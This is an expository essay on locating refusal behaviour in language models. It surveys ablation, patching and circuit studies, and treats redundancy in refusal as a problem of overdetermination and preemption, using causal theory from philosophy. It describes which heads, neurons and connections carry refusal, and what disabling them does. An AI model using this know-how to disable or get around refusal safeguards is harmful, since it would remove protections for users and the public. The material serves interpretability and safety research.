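# Multiple realizability and overdetermination in locating safety behaviour in neural networks

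## How researchers locate a behaviour inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Much of the field is localisation, in which researchers choose a behaviour and intervene on parts of the network to find the ones it depends on. Refusal, in which a language model declines to answer a harmful request, is the safety behaviour whose internal workings they have studied most. If a small set of parts produced refusal, a developer could monitor those parts, strengthen them, or check that later training had not changed them. But networks are redundant, and several sets with no parts in common may each be able to produce the same behaviour. It is then unclear what it means to call one of them "the" mechanism.

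Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, attributed the refusal of harmful requests, such as how to build a weapon, to a few attention heads in Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat, because the model answered many more of these requests when they disabled those heads. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, attributed this kind of behaviour to about 5 per cent of a model's MLP neurons. When they copied the activity of those neurons from a safety-trained model into a version without the safety training, they restored about 90 per cent of the trained model's safety performance. The two sets have no components in common, because attention heads and MLP neurons are different parts of a network, but each set passed the test its researchers chose.

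The comparison is imperfect because Chen's team did their own safety training, so the two teams never studied the same model. But Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, have since found both safety-related heads and safety-related neurons in each of six models. These networks may have two separate ways of refusing, either of which is sufficient. Or the heads and neurons may be successive steps in one mechanism, which is how Chu and colleagues interpret them. The two older experiments cannot settle this, partly because they were different kinds of experiment.

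### The parts

Almost all of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current chat models. For every token of text (a word or a piece of one), a transformer carries a long vector of numbers from layer to layer, the residual stream. A layer changes the stream only by adding to it. First the layer's attention heads add their outputs, then a second block, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, adds its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update (leaving out a rescaling step) as

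hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

where hₖ is the stream after layer k and h′ₖ is the stream once the heads of that layer have made their addition. Over many layers the final stream becomes a plain sum: the vector for the input token plus everything that the heads and MLPs have added on the way. A sum keeps no record of who supplied what. Two heads in different layers can add nearly the same vector, and for the layers above both of them it makes no difference which one did. This is one reason why redundancy comes easily to transformers.

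An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It computes a weight for each token so far and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. An MLP neuron works at only one position. It computes a single number, its activation, from the stream there, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. As Chu and colleagues point out, a neuron therefore cannot compare tokens. A dangerous word elsewhere in the prompt can influence it only through attention heads.

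Heads and neurons are built into a network's architecture, but researchers identify other parts after training. A direction is a fixed vector in residual stream space. Projecting the stream onto this vector gives the direction's strength, and adding or subtracting the vector changes that strength. A refusal direction is one whose strength affects whether the model refuses. Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, researchers also train sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many of them are easier to interpret than neurons.

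A component is anything in the network that one can intervene on, such as a head, a neuron, a direction, a feature, a weight or a connection. Two components of different kinds can be the same contribution described in two ways. For example, if a head pushes the residual stream along a refusal direction, it would be a mistake to count the head and the direction as two mechanisms.

### Switching parts off and swapping their values

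The basic experiment is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. A component can't simply be switched off, so the experimenter replaces its normal activation with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over many inputs, and resampling ablation uses its activation on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because an activation of zero has no special meaning.

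Mean ablation can also set neurons to a combination of values that they never take on any input. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example of two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle, so their mean is the circle's centre. Mueller accepts zero ablation for sparse autoencoder features, which are zero by default. The choice of ablation value can reverse the ranking of competing methods, which is why *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of work, reports several checks instead of a single score.

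Resampling becomes more precise when the other input is a near twin of the first. Chu and colleagues work with pairs such as "Explain how to make a bomb using everyday items" and the same sentence with "model" in place of "bomb". A safety-trained model should refuse only the request about the bomb. In the jargon, the run that shows the behaviour is the clean run (here, a little confusingly, the harmful prompt) and its twin is the corrupted run. There are then two ways to swap:

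- Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. The experimenter gives the model the harmful prompt, overwrites one component with its value from the harmless twin, and checks whether the refusal goes away.
- Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. The experimenter gives the model the harmless prompt, inserts the component's value from the harmful one, and checks whether a refusal appears.

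Neither can detect a component that has the same activation on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that has to name the country led by Angela Merkel, where Joe Biden replaces her in the second prompt. Swapping activations finds the components that process the difference between Merkel and Biden. It misses any components that encode that the answer should be a country, though the model may need those just as much.

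The size of the change is the indirect effect of the component:

effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

Here S is one or more components, and M is a measure of the behaviour, such as the share of prompts refused or the log-odds of a refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a continuous measure for exploratory work. A yes-or-no measure can show no effect for a component that contributes substantially without changing the outcome, and can attribute the whole effect to the component that finally changes it.

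### Circuits, and three kinds of set

Single components seldom account for a whole behaviour, so researchers look for circuits. They treat the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that they think carries out the behaviour. To see what the circuit does alone, they commonly hold everything outside it at constant values, such as zeros or means. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes this practice in its formal account of circuits.

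A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour of the whole network in this condition, sparse if it takes up a small fraction of the graph, and complete if it leaves out nothing that contributes. Completeness is by far the hardest of these to check. In the original test, researchers remove the same components from the circuit and from the full network, then check whether the two still agree. They have to repeat this for every selection of components inside the circuit, and a circuit of only twenty components has more than a million selections. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, therefore follow others in using a test that needs less computation. They remove the whole circuit from the network and see whether the behaviour collapses.

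Redundancy puts these standards in conflict. Chen, Yang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical, parallel paths, either of which is enough to produce the output. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will keep one path and discard the other, since the second adds size without improving faithfulness. A second search may keep the other path. Two teams could therefore follow the method correctly and report circuits with no parts in common.

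It helps to set the word "circuit" aside for a moment and ask what an intervention can establish about a set of components.

- A sufficient set produces the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated.
- A disabling set is one whose removal stops the behaviour.
- An inducing set is one on which an intervention brings the behaviour about where it was absent.

None of these properties implies another. A alone is a disabling set but not a sufficient one if refusal needs both A and B, and the reverse is true if either is enough. Inducing sets and sufficient sets are the easiest to confuse, because Heimersheim and Nanda, like many others, describe denoising as a test of whether activations are "sufficient to restore" a behaviour. But in denoising the rest of the network keeps running, and the inserted value already contains the results of earlier computation.

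Their example is an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into the answer. Denoising that neuron alone restores the answer, because the inserted activation comes from a run in which the head and both words were intact. The neuron is therefore an inducing set, even though it could not produce the answer in an ordinary run with the head ablated.

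Something similar may explain the two accounts of refusal. Zhou and colleagues looked for a disabling set, and Chen, Wang and colleagues looked for an inducing one. If attention heads detect harmful words and later neurons use that signal to promote refusal, both tests will succeed on sets with no shared members, even if the network has no redundancy. Chu and colleagues have evidence for such a chain. They zeroed the detecting heads and the safety neurons in growing numbers, and measured the remaining contribution of certain later heads that add the refusal signal while the model writes its answer. The contribution fell, and removing the neurons reduced it more than removing the heads did. The later parts therefore depend on the earlier ones, though other routes to refusal could still exist.

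An inducing test on weights gave a different result. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. Copying the MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals of harmful requests as copying the attention weights. This is evidence about which weights can carry refusal into another model. It does not contradict Zhou and colleagues, because the experiment did not test what happens when attention heads are removed from a safety-trained model.

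An experiment usually tests for only one of the three properties. The study of refusal in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) is more thorough. The researchers ranked about 261,000 connections in a model and took the top 3,000. On 64 harmful prompts the intact model refused 93.8 per cent of the time. With only the chosen connections keeping their normal values it refused 95.3 per cent, and with those connections ablated, 20.3 per cent. Barez and colleagues propose scores for the two tests:

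sufficiency of S = M(everything but S ablated) / M(intact)

necessity of S = 1 − M(S ablated) / M(intact)

By these formulas, the 3,000 connections score about 1.02 for sufficiency and 0.78 for necessity. Ablating random sets of the same size, a control that Barez and colleagues recommend, hardly changed the log-odds of refusal. The set is sufficient for refusal, and removing it nearly disables refusal. The model still refused 13 of the 64 prompts without it, so the rest of the network was evidently enough for those prompts.

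### A model with two parts

The possibilities are easier to keep apart in a toy model. It has two components, A and B, and one output, "refuse". The model refuses a harmful request whenever at least one of the two is on. What differs between the variants is when each component comes on:

| Variant | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both act at once | A on, B on: refuses | B on: refuses | A on: refuses | answers |
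| B acts only if A is removed | A on, B off: refuses | B on: refuses | A on: refuses | answers |
| A and B divide the inputs: request about weapons | A on, B off: refuses | answers | A on: refuses | answers |
| A and B divide the inputs: request about fraud | A off, B on: refuses | B on: refuses | answers | answers |

When both act at once, philosophers speak of symmetric overdetermination. When A produces the effect and thereby keeps B from doing so, they speak of preemption. Mueller applies both ideas to neural networks. In the table the two arrangements give the same output in every column, and an experimenter who records only whether the model refused has no way to tell them apart. The difference lies in the activity of B while A is still in place. (Real backups tend to be weaker than the component they stand in for, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, so removing A often leaves a visible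 dent. The toy model ignores this.)

In both arrangements, A and B are each sufficient for refusal, and only ablating both disables it. When B is a backup, it is off in every ordinary run and contributes nothing to the model's refusals. It still passes the test for a sufficient set because the test ablates A, which switches B on. A positive result for sufficiency can therefore be an artefact of the experiment.

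When the two components handle different inputs, there is no redundancy on any single input. For a request about weapons, A is sufficient and disabling, and B does nothing; for a request about fraud, the roles are reversed. If one team tests only with weapons requests and another only with fraud requests, they will report two sets with no common member, each of which passes both tests, and the model will appear to have a backup. If a third team mixes the two kinds of request equally, removing A will halve the refusal rate, and they may conclude that A contributes half of the effect on every request, when it actually produces the whole effect on weapons requests and none of it on fraud requests.

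The standard methods do little to prevent this mistake. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual workflow takes a dataset representing a task and returns one circuit, without checking whether the network processes all the examples in the same way. The problem arises even in narrow tasks. In indirect object identification, a standard exercise, the model has to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites an earlier finding that different sentence templates for this task lead to systematically different circuits.

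A component can also be redundant on some inputs but not on others. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which raise the activation of a neuron that predicts country names. Either might be enough on a question full of both kinds of term, but the geographical neuron would have no backup on a purely geographical question. An average over a dataset can therefore hide redundancy or suggest it where there is none.

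Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched the small language model GPT-2 for a circuit that performs indirect object identification, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits they found have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, or 4.1 per cent of all the connections in either. Each circuit gets every example right when run alone, so each appears sufficient for the task. But removing either one from the full network drops accuracy to about 46 per cent, roughly what guessing between two names would give, even though more than 91 per cent of the other circuit is still in place. This differs from the toy model, where B still does the job after A is removed. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the rest of the network, which was inactive when each circuit ran alone, interferes with the remaining circuit.

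Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that their circuits coexist in the normal operation of the model, whereas backup components become active after an ablation. The evidence that the circuits coexist in normal operation is weaker than the evidence that both work in isolation. They tested each circuit with everything outside it set to zero, and a component that is idle in ordinary runs can pass that kind of test, as B does when it is a backup.

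### What a finding about location may claim

Reports of such experiments move easily between claims of very different strength. Five of them are worth keeping apart:

- The part contributes to the behaviour. This is the weakest claim, and redundancy can already hide it: when A and B both act, removing either one changes nothing, though both are at work.
- The part is sufficient. This has to hold with the rest ablated, and it always holds relative to some set of prompts and some way of ablating.
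- The part is necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. Where there is a spare, this is false even of the component that is in fact producing the refusal.
- The part is the only one that does this. No test on a single set can establish as much, since the claim is about all the other sets. Barez and colleagues make the point about refusal itself: a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only internal structure that represents it.
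- The part is "the mechanism". Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" for the organisation of activations and transformations that together produce a behaviour, a definition that leaves room for more than one. The definite article does not. Chen, Jin and colleagues would drop it, and treat every circuit that a search turns up as one valid realisation among many. Whether they are right depends on more than overlap, since two circuits with few connections in common might still carry out the same computation in different places.

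## When two components are each enough to produce the behaviour

In one arrangement of the toy model, a harmful request switches on both A and B, and the model refuses. Either component alone would have made it refuse. Did A cause the refusal, or B, or both, or neither? This question is about actual causes, meaning what produced this particular refusal rather than what generally produces refusals. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, mostly with examples about rocks and poison, and their disagreements carry over to experiments on networks.

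### Two rocks and one bottle

An experimenter who removes a component and checks whether the behaviour survives relies on a counterfactual theory of causation. Lewis (1973) gave the classic version in *Causation*. An event E depends on an event C if E would not have happened without C. C is a cause of E if a chain of such dependences leads from C to E.

Now suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. The rocks arrive at the same moment, and either alone would have shattered it. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would still have broken the bottle, and vice versa, so the shattering depends on neither throw. No chain of dependence links either throw to the shattering, because the bottle would still have broken if any single event in either rock's flight had not occurred. On Lewis's definition, then, neither throw is a cause, although nothing else broke the bottle. Likewise, neither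 A nor B counts as a cause of refusal, and an experimenter who ablates them one at a time will conclude that neither is involved.

Lewis put such cases aside in a footnote because "I lack firm naive opinions about them". Decades later, in *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) still found it unclear whether to call both events causes or to call only their combination a cause. But he would not accept calling one a cause and not the other. Likewise, if A and B really are on a par in a network, we should not report A as the cause of the refusal just because a search happened to return it.

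### Parts of a sufficient condition

A different tradition starts from sufficiency. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) proposes that what we call a cause is typically an INUS condition: an insufficient but non-redundant part of a condition that is unnecessary but sufficient. Components A and B both fit this definition. A can't produce a refusal by itself, since later layers have to turn its signal into words. A and working later layers are sufficient together, but the later layers are not sufficient without A. The combination is unnecessary because B with the same later layers would also produce a refusal.

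So both components are INUS conditions. But for something to be the cause on a particular occasion, Mackie also required that no other sufficient condition was present. Here both components are present and each is sufficient, so neither qualifies as the cause.

The NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed for assigning liability, has no such requirement. Dyrkolbotn (2017) explains in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that the test counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. A is necessary to the set containing A and the later layers, and B is necessary to the set containing B and the later layers, so both count as causes. This seems the natural verdict for a court to reach when two people each gave the victim a lethal dose.

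An experimenter can apply the NESS test by finding a sufficient set of components and then removing one member to see whether the behaviour stops. This identifies both A and B, which single ablations in the full network miss.

### Influence

Lewis's own later answer was that C influences E if a range of changes to C would have changed whether, when or how E happened. He compared looking for influence to wiggling one part of an unfamiliar machine to see what else moves.

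Lewis's account of causation as influence makes no difference if the only possible outputs are "refuse" and "answer", because no change to A alters the output while B is on. But real refusals vary. Suppose that removing A changes a long apology into a curt "I can't help with that". The model still refuses, but A influenced how it refused. If B has about as much influence, Lewis would call A and B joint causes.

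This counts too many things as causes. Lewis pointed out that a distant planet's gravity slightly changes the path of Suzy's rock, and so slightly changes the shattering. The problem is worse in a network, where almost any active component will slightly shift the output probabilities. Lewis replied that influence comes in degrees and that we may ignore negligible amounts. That is reasonable, but someone then has to choose a threshold, and redundant components are the most likely to fall below it.

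### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The most precise account comes from computer science. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined actual causes in 2001 and revised the definition in 2005. Halpern revised it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). All three versions describe a situation using variables and equations that determine each variable's value given the others. In the toy model, the variables A, B and R (for refusal) are each 0 or 1, and the equation for the output is R = A or B.

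Let X be one or more variables with actual values x. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- AC1. X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2. There is a set W of other variables, and there are other values x′ for X, such that the outcome fails when X is set to x′ and W is held at certain values.
- AC3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

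The versions differ over the values that W may take in AC2. In the modified version of 2015, one may only freeze W at the values it actually had. In the earlier versions one may also set W to values it did not have, at the price of a further condition: once X gets its actual values back, the outcome must return, even if W keeps its altered values and any of the remaining variables are put back to their actual ones. (The 2005 version requires this even if only some of W is altered.)

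Under the modified version, setting A alone to 0 leaves B at 1, whether or not B is frozen, so the model still refuses. A by itself is therefore not a cause, and by the same reasoning neither is B. If both are set to 0, the model answers. Since changing only one of them would not have been enough, A = 1 and B = 1 are jointly the cause, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

Under the earlier versions, we can put B in W and set it to 0. The model then refuses if A is 1 and answers if A is 0, so A is a cause. By the same argument, B is also a cause.

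Halpern sees it as an advantage of the modified version that it distinguishes this case from one in which both components are needed. If R = A and B, removing either component stops the refusal, and all three versions count each component as a cause by itself. When either component is enough, the earlier versions still count each as a cause, but the modified version treats the two together as one cause with two parts. In this simple model, the modified version's causes are the smallest disabling sets for the run in question. The earlier versions correspond to removing B first and then testing A.

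In a transformer, A and B both add to the residual stream, and later layers take the sum as input rather than each contribution separately. Halpern discusses a parallel case in which two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote, and a machine adds up the votes. Including the machine in the model doesn't change the verdicts about what caused the measure to pass. But removing either vote would lower the tally from two to one, even though the measure would still pass.

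Another of Halpern's examples shows that the choice of variables can change what counts as a cause. We can add three variables to the toy model, "A acted alone", "B acted alone" and "both acted", and have the model refuse if any of them is 1. In the actual run the first two are 0. If we freeze them there and set A to 0, all three are 0 and the model answers. A was only part of a cause before, but now it is a cause, and the same is true of B. If we instead add only "B acted alone", and have the model refuse when either that variable or A is 1, then A is a cause and B is not even part of one. Halpern defends this on the grounds that adding such variables suggests we care how the outcome came about as well as whether it did. Interpretability researchers have somewhat less freedom, because they can only freeze a variable that corresponds to something in the network. But they can still choose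 between heads, neurons and features, and each choice may give a different list of causes.

The definition works on trained networks if they are small. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, used the modified version to explain predictions from inputs with up to 28 related yes-or-no variables, such as a loan applicant's income and expenses. They found more than one minimal cause in 68.7 per cent of cases. This is not a rate of overdetermination, because there are two minimal causes when both components are needed and only one when either is enough. The causes they found are also features of the input, not internal components such as the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7b-chat.

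### Unequal contributions

A and B are equal, but the two contributions in Dyrkolbotn's example are not. One dose of poison is lethal. Jane gives Bob half a dose, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. By the NESS test, Jane is not a cause, because any sufficient set that includes her half dose must also include Julie's dose, which is enough on its own. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, Jane is not even part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn finds this hard to accept, since some of the poison in Bob's body came from her.

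Suppose Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose. Saving Bob would then require changing both Jane's and Julie's actions, so under the modified definition Jane becomes part of the cause. Whether Jane is part of the cause therefore depends on what else Julie could have done.

This matters in practice for a network. Suppose refusal takes one unit, and head B contributes a full unit and head A half a unit. If the experimenter ablates B to zero, the refusal stops, and A looks irrelevant. If the experimenter ablates B to its average, and that average happens to be half a unit, the refusal continues until the experimenter ablates A too. A can therefore be part of the cause under mean ablation but not under zero ablation, even though the original run is the same.

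### Degrees of responsibility

A yes-or-no verdict also hides how much redundancy there is. With ten spare components instead of one, A would still be a cause under the earlier definitions. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore proposed a degree of responsibility, building on the version of 2001:

responsibility of A = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on A. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. In the toy model, switching off B is enough, so k is 1 and A's degree is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. B's degree is the same. If both components are needed, k is 0 and each has a degree of 1, so the degrees do not have to add up to one. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each winning voter's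 degree is 1.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, reports experiments in which the measure predicted people's judgements of responsibility better than a simple counterfactual model did. Those results concern people, so the measure's use for networks needs a different justification, and Chockler and Halpern suggest fault tolerance. If a component has a degree of 1, its failure alone stops the behaviour. If no component has a degree above 1/2, the behaviour survives the loss of any single one. Low degrees are therefore desirable for refusal, because an attacker who wants to disable it will have to find at least two components.

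### The same removal, measured twice

So far the toy model has been all or nothing. A more realistic version gives a probability of refusal:

p = sigmoid(6(a + b − 0.5))

where a and b are the activations of the two components, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The number that goes into the sigmoid is the logit, or log-odds, of refusal.

With a = b = 1, the logit is 9 and the model refuses with probability 0.9999. Removing either component reduces the logit to 3 and the probability to 0.953. Removing both reduces the logit to −3 and the probability to 0.047. In logits, removing each component alone has an effect of 6 and removing both has an effect of 12, so the effects add up exactly and there is no redundancy. Refusal looks like a textbook case of overdetermination when the effects are measured in probability, because removing either component lowers it by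 only about 0.05, while removing both lowers it by about 0.95.

Now change the 0.5 in the formula to 1.5. The components contribute just what they did before, but the model refuses reliably only when both are on:

| Arrangement | Measure | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (0.5) | Probability | 0.047 | 0.952 |
| Either is enough (0.5) | Logit | 6 | 12 |
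| Both are needed (1.5) | Probability | 0.905 | 0.952 |
| Both are needed (1.5) | Logit | 6 | 12 |

The two arrangements are indistinguishable in logits. The components are redundant in one and jointly necessary in the other only because their sum lies in a different place relative to the threshold for refusing. Redundancy therefore depends on which output one measures, and the claim that A and B are redundant is incomplete unless it names that output, such as the probability of refusal or the logit.

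Whether to use the probability or the logit depends on the question. A developer who wants to know whether the model will refuse cares about the probability, and for that purpose the second component is redundant. A researcher who wants to know what contributes to refusal should look at the logit, where the effects of both components are clear.

Measuring the logit can also miss a component's contribution. Suppose that a neuron between the two components and the output passes on a + b only up to a maximum of 1, and that the logit is 12 times the neuron's output minus 6. With both components on, the logit is 6. Removing one leaves it at 6, and removing both lowers it to −6. The components are therefore redundant for the logit as well as for the probability. To see that each contributes, one has to measure the neuron's input, which falls from 2 to 1 when either is removed.

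Mueller gives a real example of how much changing the measuring point can reveal. Marks and colleagues had published a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a very small language model. The circuit included a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing leading into that feature. Mueller reran the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's final output. He found features for particular numbers, which feed into features for lists of numbers, which feed into features for increasing sequences. He does not show that these features were redundant. The output can fail to depend on a component for reasons other than redundancy, even when it depends on something further along that the component affects. In his illustration, a hiker sees a boulder coming, ducks and lives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended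 on the ducking, but the hiker would also have lived if there had been no boulder.

### Shapley shares

The usual tool for dividing credit between components that produce an effect together is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. To calculate it, researchers remove all the components and put them back one at a time, repeating this for every possible order. A component's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the outcome when it is put back.

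Two components can be added in only two orders. In the version of the model where either is enough, A raises the probability of refusal by 0.905 if it is added first and by 0.047 if it is added second. A's share is the average of the two, 0.476. B's share is the same, so together they account for the full 0.952. This is an advantage over single ablations, whose effects add up to less than a tenth of that total.

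But in the version where both are needed, A adds 0.047 if it comes first and 0.905 if it comes second, so its average share is again 0.476. Two components get equal shares whenever their roles in the calculation are interchangeable. This holds even if one of them is an idle backup, because the calculation uses only the outputs under each removal. It also holds if A handles weapons requests and B handles an equal number of fraud requests. The shares only divide the total between the components, so a share of one half does not mean that A produces half the refusals, or that removing it would halve them. Predicting what would happen if A were removed requires the separate effects that went into the average.

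The degree of responsibility does distinguish the first two cases. It is 1/2 for each component when either is enough to produce the behaviour, and 1 for each when both are needed.

### What ablation misses

Mueller's 2024 paper uses these puzzles to criticise interpretability research. In his example, two neurons each raise a third neuron's activation nearly to the level that produces some behaviour. When both are active, the third neuron is on the flat part of its response curve, and removing either one barely lowers its activation. A search that tests one component at a time will therefore discard both. Because the errors consistently leave out redundant causes, they do not cancel out over many experiments, and nobody knows how many causes are missed or of what kind.

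He argues that this must happen often, because redundancy is common in trained networks. Researchers can prune away many of a network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, without losing much performance. This suggests redundancy only indirectly, because a weight that can be deleted without hurting performance may be a spare, or it may never have done anything.

Mueller's main remedy is to inject activations as well as remove them. In the sigmoid example, this means starting from a run in which both components are off and switching on A. If either component is enough, the probability of refusal rises by 0.905, whereas removing A from the normal run lowered it by only 0.047. If both are needed, switching on A raises the probability by only 0.047, and removing A lowers it by 0.905. Doing both experiments therefore detects the components in either arrangement and distinguishes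 the two arrangements. The drawback is false positives, since a component that can induce a refusal may do nothing in ordinary runs. Mueller also thinks that some search over combinations of components may be necessary, though trying every combination is infeasible.

One of the two objections he considers is that missing a few components is acceptable when there are so many to search. He answers that some kinds of behaviour may be encoded more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions will bias the results, not just leave them incomplete. That seems right, and it matters particularly for refusal. If safety training tends to produce backup mechanisms for refusal, ablating one component at a time will make refusal look more fragile, or more narrowly located, than it is.

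The other objection is that the philosophers' puzzles concern events that either happen or don't, while the quantities in a network are continuous, so even a redundant component should have some effect. Mueller replies that the effect may be very small, and that researchers usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds some cutoff, so the yes-or-no problem returns. For instance, a cutoff of 0.1 on the probability of refusal would exclude both components in the example. But the objection is stronger than he allows, because each component has half of the total effect when measured in logits, and no sensible cutoff would exclude it. His reply holds when the effect saturates inside the network, as it does with his third neuron, or when researchers choose a measure that saturates.

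Mueller concedes much of this at the end of the paper. He writes that when several components of a language model contribute to the same result, their effects will often be additive, in which case each can be found on its own. He also says that simultaneous overdetermination had not yet been demonstrated in large language models, though there were already examples of preemption and evidence that overdetermination was possible.

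Showing that two sets of components overdetermine a behaviour would require several measurements on the same prompts. Both sets have to be active in the intact model. Removing either one has to leave the behaviour nearly unchanged, without the other becoming more active to compensate, and removing both has to eliminate it. The two GPT-2 circuits that Chen, Jin and colleagues found do not meet these conditions, because removing either one reduced the model to guessing.

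## When a backup component acts only after another is removed

In the toy model's second arrangement, preemption, A produces the refusal and B becomes active only if A is removed. The credit for the refusal therefore belongs to A alone, whereas A and B might share it when both are active.

### Early and late preemption

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him. The second sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire. The death does not depend on the first assassin's taking aim, because the second would have fired if she had not, but she is still the one who killed the dictator.

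Tracing Lewis's chains of dependence correctly identifies the first assassin as the cause of the death. By the time the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has stood down, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. No such chain leads from the second assassin to the death. Philosophers call this early preemption, because the backup process stops before the main one finishes.

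A backup in a transformer can work the same way. Suppose component A writes a refusal signal into the residual stream at layer 10, component B at layer 15 stays off if the signal is present, and layer 20 turns the signal into words. If we delete the signal before layer 15, B turns on and the model still refuses. If we delete it between layers 15 and 20, B has already stayed off, so the model answers. Where we delete A's signal therefore determines whether the refusal depends on it.

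In late preemption, the backup process is still running when the effect occurs. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. The shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point in its flight, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway. Lewis's original theory requires a chain of dependence between cause and effect, so it can't count Suzy's throw as a cause.

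Lewis tried several repairs. He considered treating a slightly later shattering as a different event, but this counts too many things as causes. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, dinner becomes a cause of the victim's death. He then proposed that Suzy's throw is a cause because the process from it to the shattering is just like one in which Billy is absent and the shattering depends on her throw. In his later theory of influence, Suzy's throw is a cause because a lighter rock from her would have changed the shattering, while a lighter rock from Billy would not. But an earlier throw by Billy would also have changed it, and Lewis has to dismiss that alteration as too distant from what happened.

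A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so two components can't race each other while the model computes a single token. Late preemption could still occur over a whole answer. For example, if the model declines in the first sentence, a mechanism that would have cut off a harmful answer in the third sentence never acts.

A related case is trumping. A major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers advance because they obey the senior officer. They heard the sergeant, but his order made no difference. Similarly, B might be active on every harmful request but have no effect on later layers whenever A's output is present. Showing that B contributes therefore requires checking both that it is active and that its output affects later layers.

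### The Halpern-Pearl test with a backup

To handle this case, the Halpern-Pearl definition needs the backup's activity as a variable of its own. Let H be 1 for a harmful request. The equations are:

A = H

B = H and not A

R = A or B

In the actual run, A is 1, B is 0 and the model refuses. The modified definition lets us freeze B at its actual value of 0. If we then set A to 0, the model answers. A is therefore a cause by itself, whereas in the symmetric case it was only part of a cause. B is not a cause, because the model would still refuse if B were switched on.

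Halpern treats Suzy and Billy in this way. If the only variables are who threw and whether the bottle broke, the two children's throws have the same causal status, so he adds variables for whose rock hit the bottle. With "Billy's rock hits" held at 0, Suzy's throw is a cause.

Another of Halpern's examples makes this verdict less secure. A railway engineer flips a switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way, and it seems wrong to say that flipping the switch caused the arrival. But if we freeze "the train takes the left track" at 0 and undo the flip, the train doesn't arrive, so the flip passes the test. Halpern avoids this result by requiring the imagined situation to be at least as normal as the real one, and it isn't normal for a train to stay off the left track when the switch points there.

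However, A, B and the refusal have the same structure as the flip, the left track and the arrival. A backup that stays off after A is removed is abnormal in the same way as the train, and by that standard A would no longer count as the cause. The test gives the intuitive answer about A only if we accept the frozen state as a fair comparison.

### Whether the backup belongs to the mechanism

B did not cause this refusal, but researchers usually want a mechanism to explain more than one event. Including B lets them explain why refusal is robust. Someone who knows only about A will wrongly predict that the model stops refusing when A fails.

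The case against including B is that it did nothing in this run, so we could delete it without changing the output or any other component's activity. Including it turns a description of what the network does into a description of what it would do under conditions that may never arise. It is also unclear where to stop, since a third component may become active once both A and B are removed.

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing two claims. "A produced this refusal" is about what actually caused the refusal, which doesn't include B. "This model refuses through A, or through B if A fails" is a general claim about the model, and it is false without B. The general claim also requires that B's takeover be part of how the network works under conditions that matter to someone. If B takes over only because an experimenter has put the network into a state it would never otherwise enter, the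 case for counting B as part of the mechanism is much weaker.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

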